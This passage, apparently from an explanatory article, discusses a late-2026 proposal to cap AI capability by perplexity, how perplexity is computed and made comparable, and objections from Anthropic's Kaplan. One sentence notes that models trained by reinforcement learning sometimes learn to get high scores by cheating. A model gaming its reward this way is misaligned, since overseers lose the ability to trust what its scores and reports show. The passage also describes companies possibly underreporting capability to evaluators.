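Companies also need to check each other if they are to slow down together. That applies to the rising limits on AI's abilities that Altman proposed on November 30, 2026, with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. It is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

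perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Perplexity has several advantages as a basis for an agreement. Measuring it doesn't require deciding what counts as cheating, which is why METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Perplexity also tends to fall smoothly as developers improve their models, so they can anticipate reaching a limit. A company can publish its model's perplexity without revealing its training methods.

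Companies would need to agree on how to measure perplexity, because they divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens average four characters and another's average five, two models that predict a text equally well could have perplexities of 8 and about 13.5. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token would solve this. Every company would also have to use the same text and keep it out of its training data, because a model trained on a text will predict it unusually well.

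OpenAI and its rival Anthropic released perplexity figures within days of each other, revealing something about their progress without giving away their training methods. Mowshowitz called OpenAI's release, which came first, an excellent sign. Kaplan released Anthropic's figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate. He also disclosed that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though computing power remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

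But Kaplan had serious objections to the measure. It leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, so it misses much of what makes models capable, and limiting it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. That could make things worse, because in reinforcement learning a model learns to get high scores, sometimes by cheating.

Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it was. It might, for instance, omit from the training data the kinds of writing used in the agreed test, if they contributed little to the skills it cared about. The published figure would be correct, and only someone who could inspect the data would detect the omission.

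An agreement could measure both perplexity and what models can do after reinforcement learning, and have assessors inspect the training data confidentially. OpenAI's current arrangements are too narrow for that. METR's first assessment covers a single reinforcement learning run, and Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which would be the first to reach any limit.
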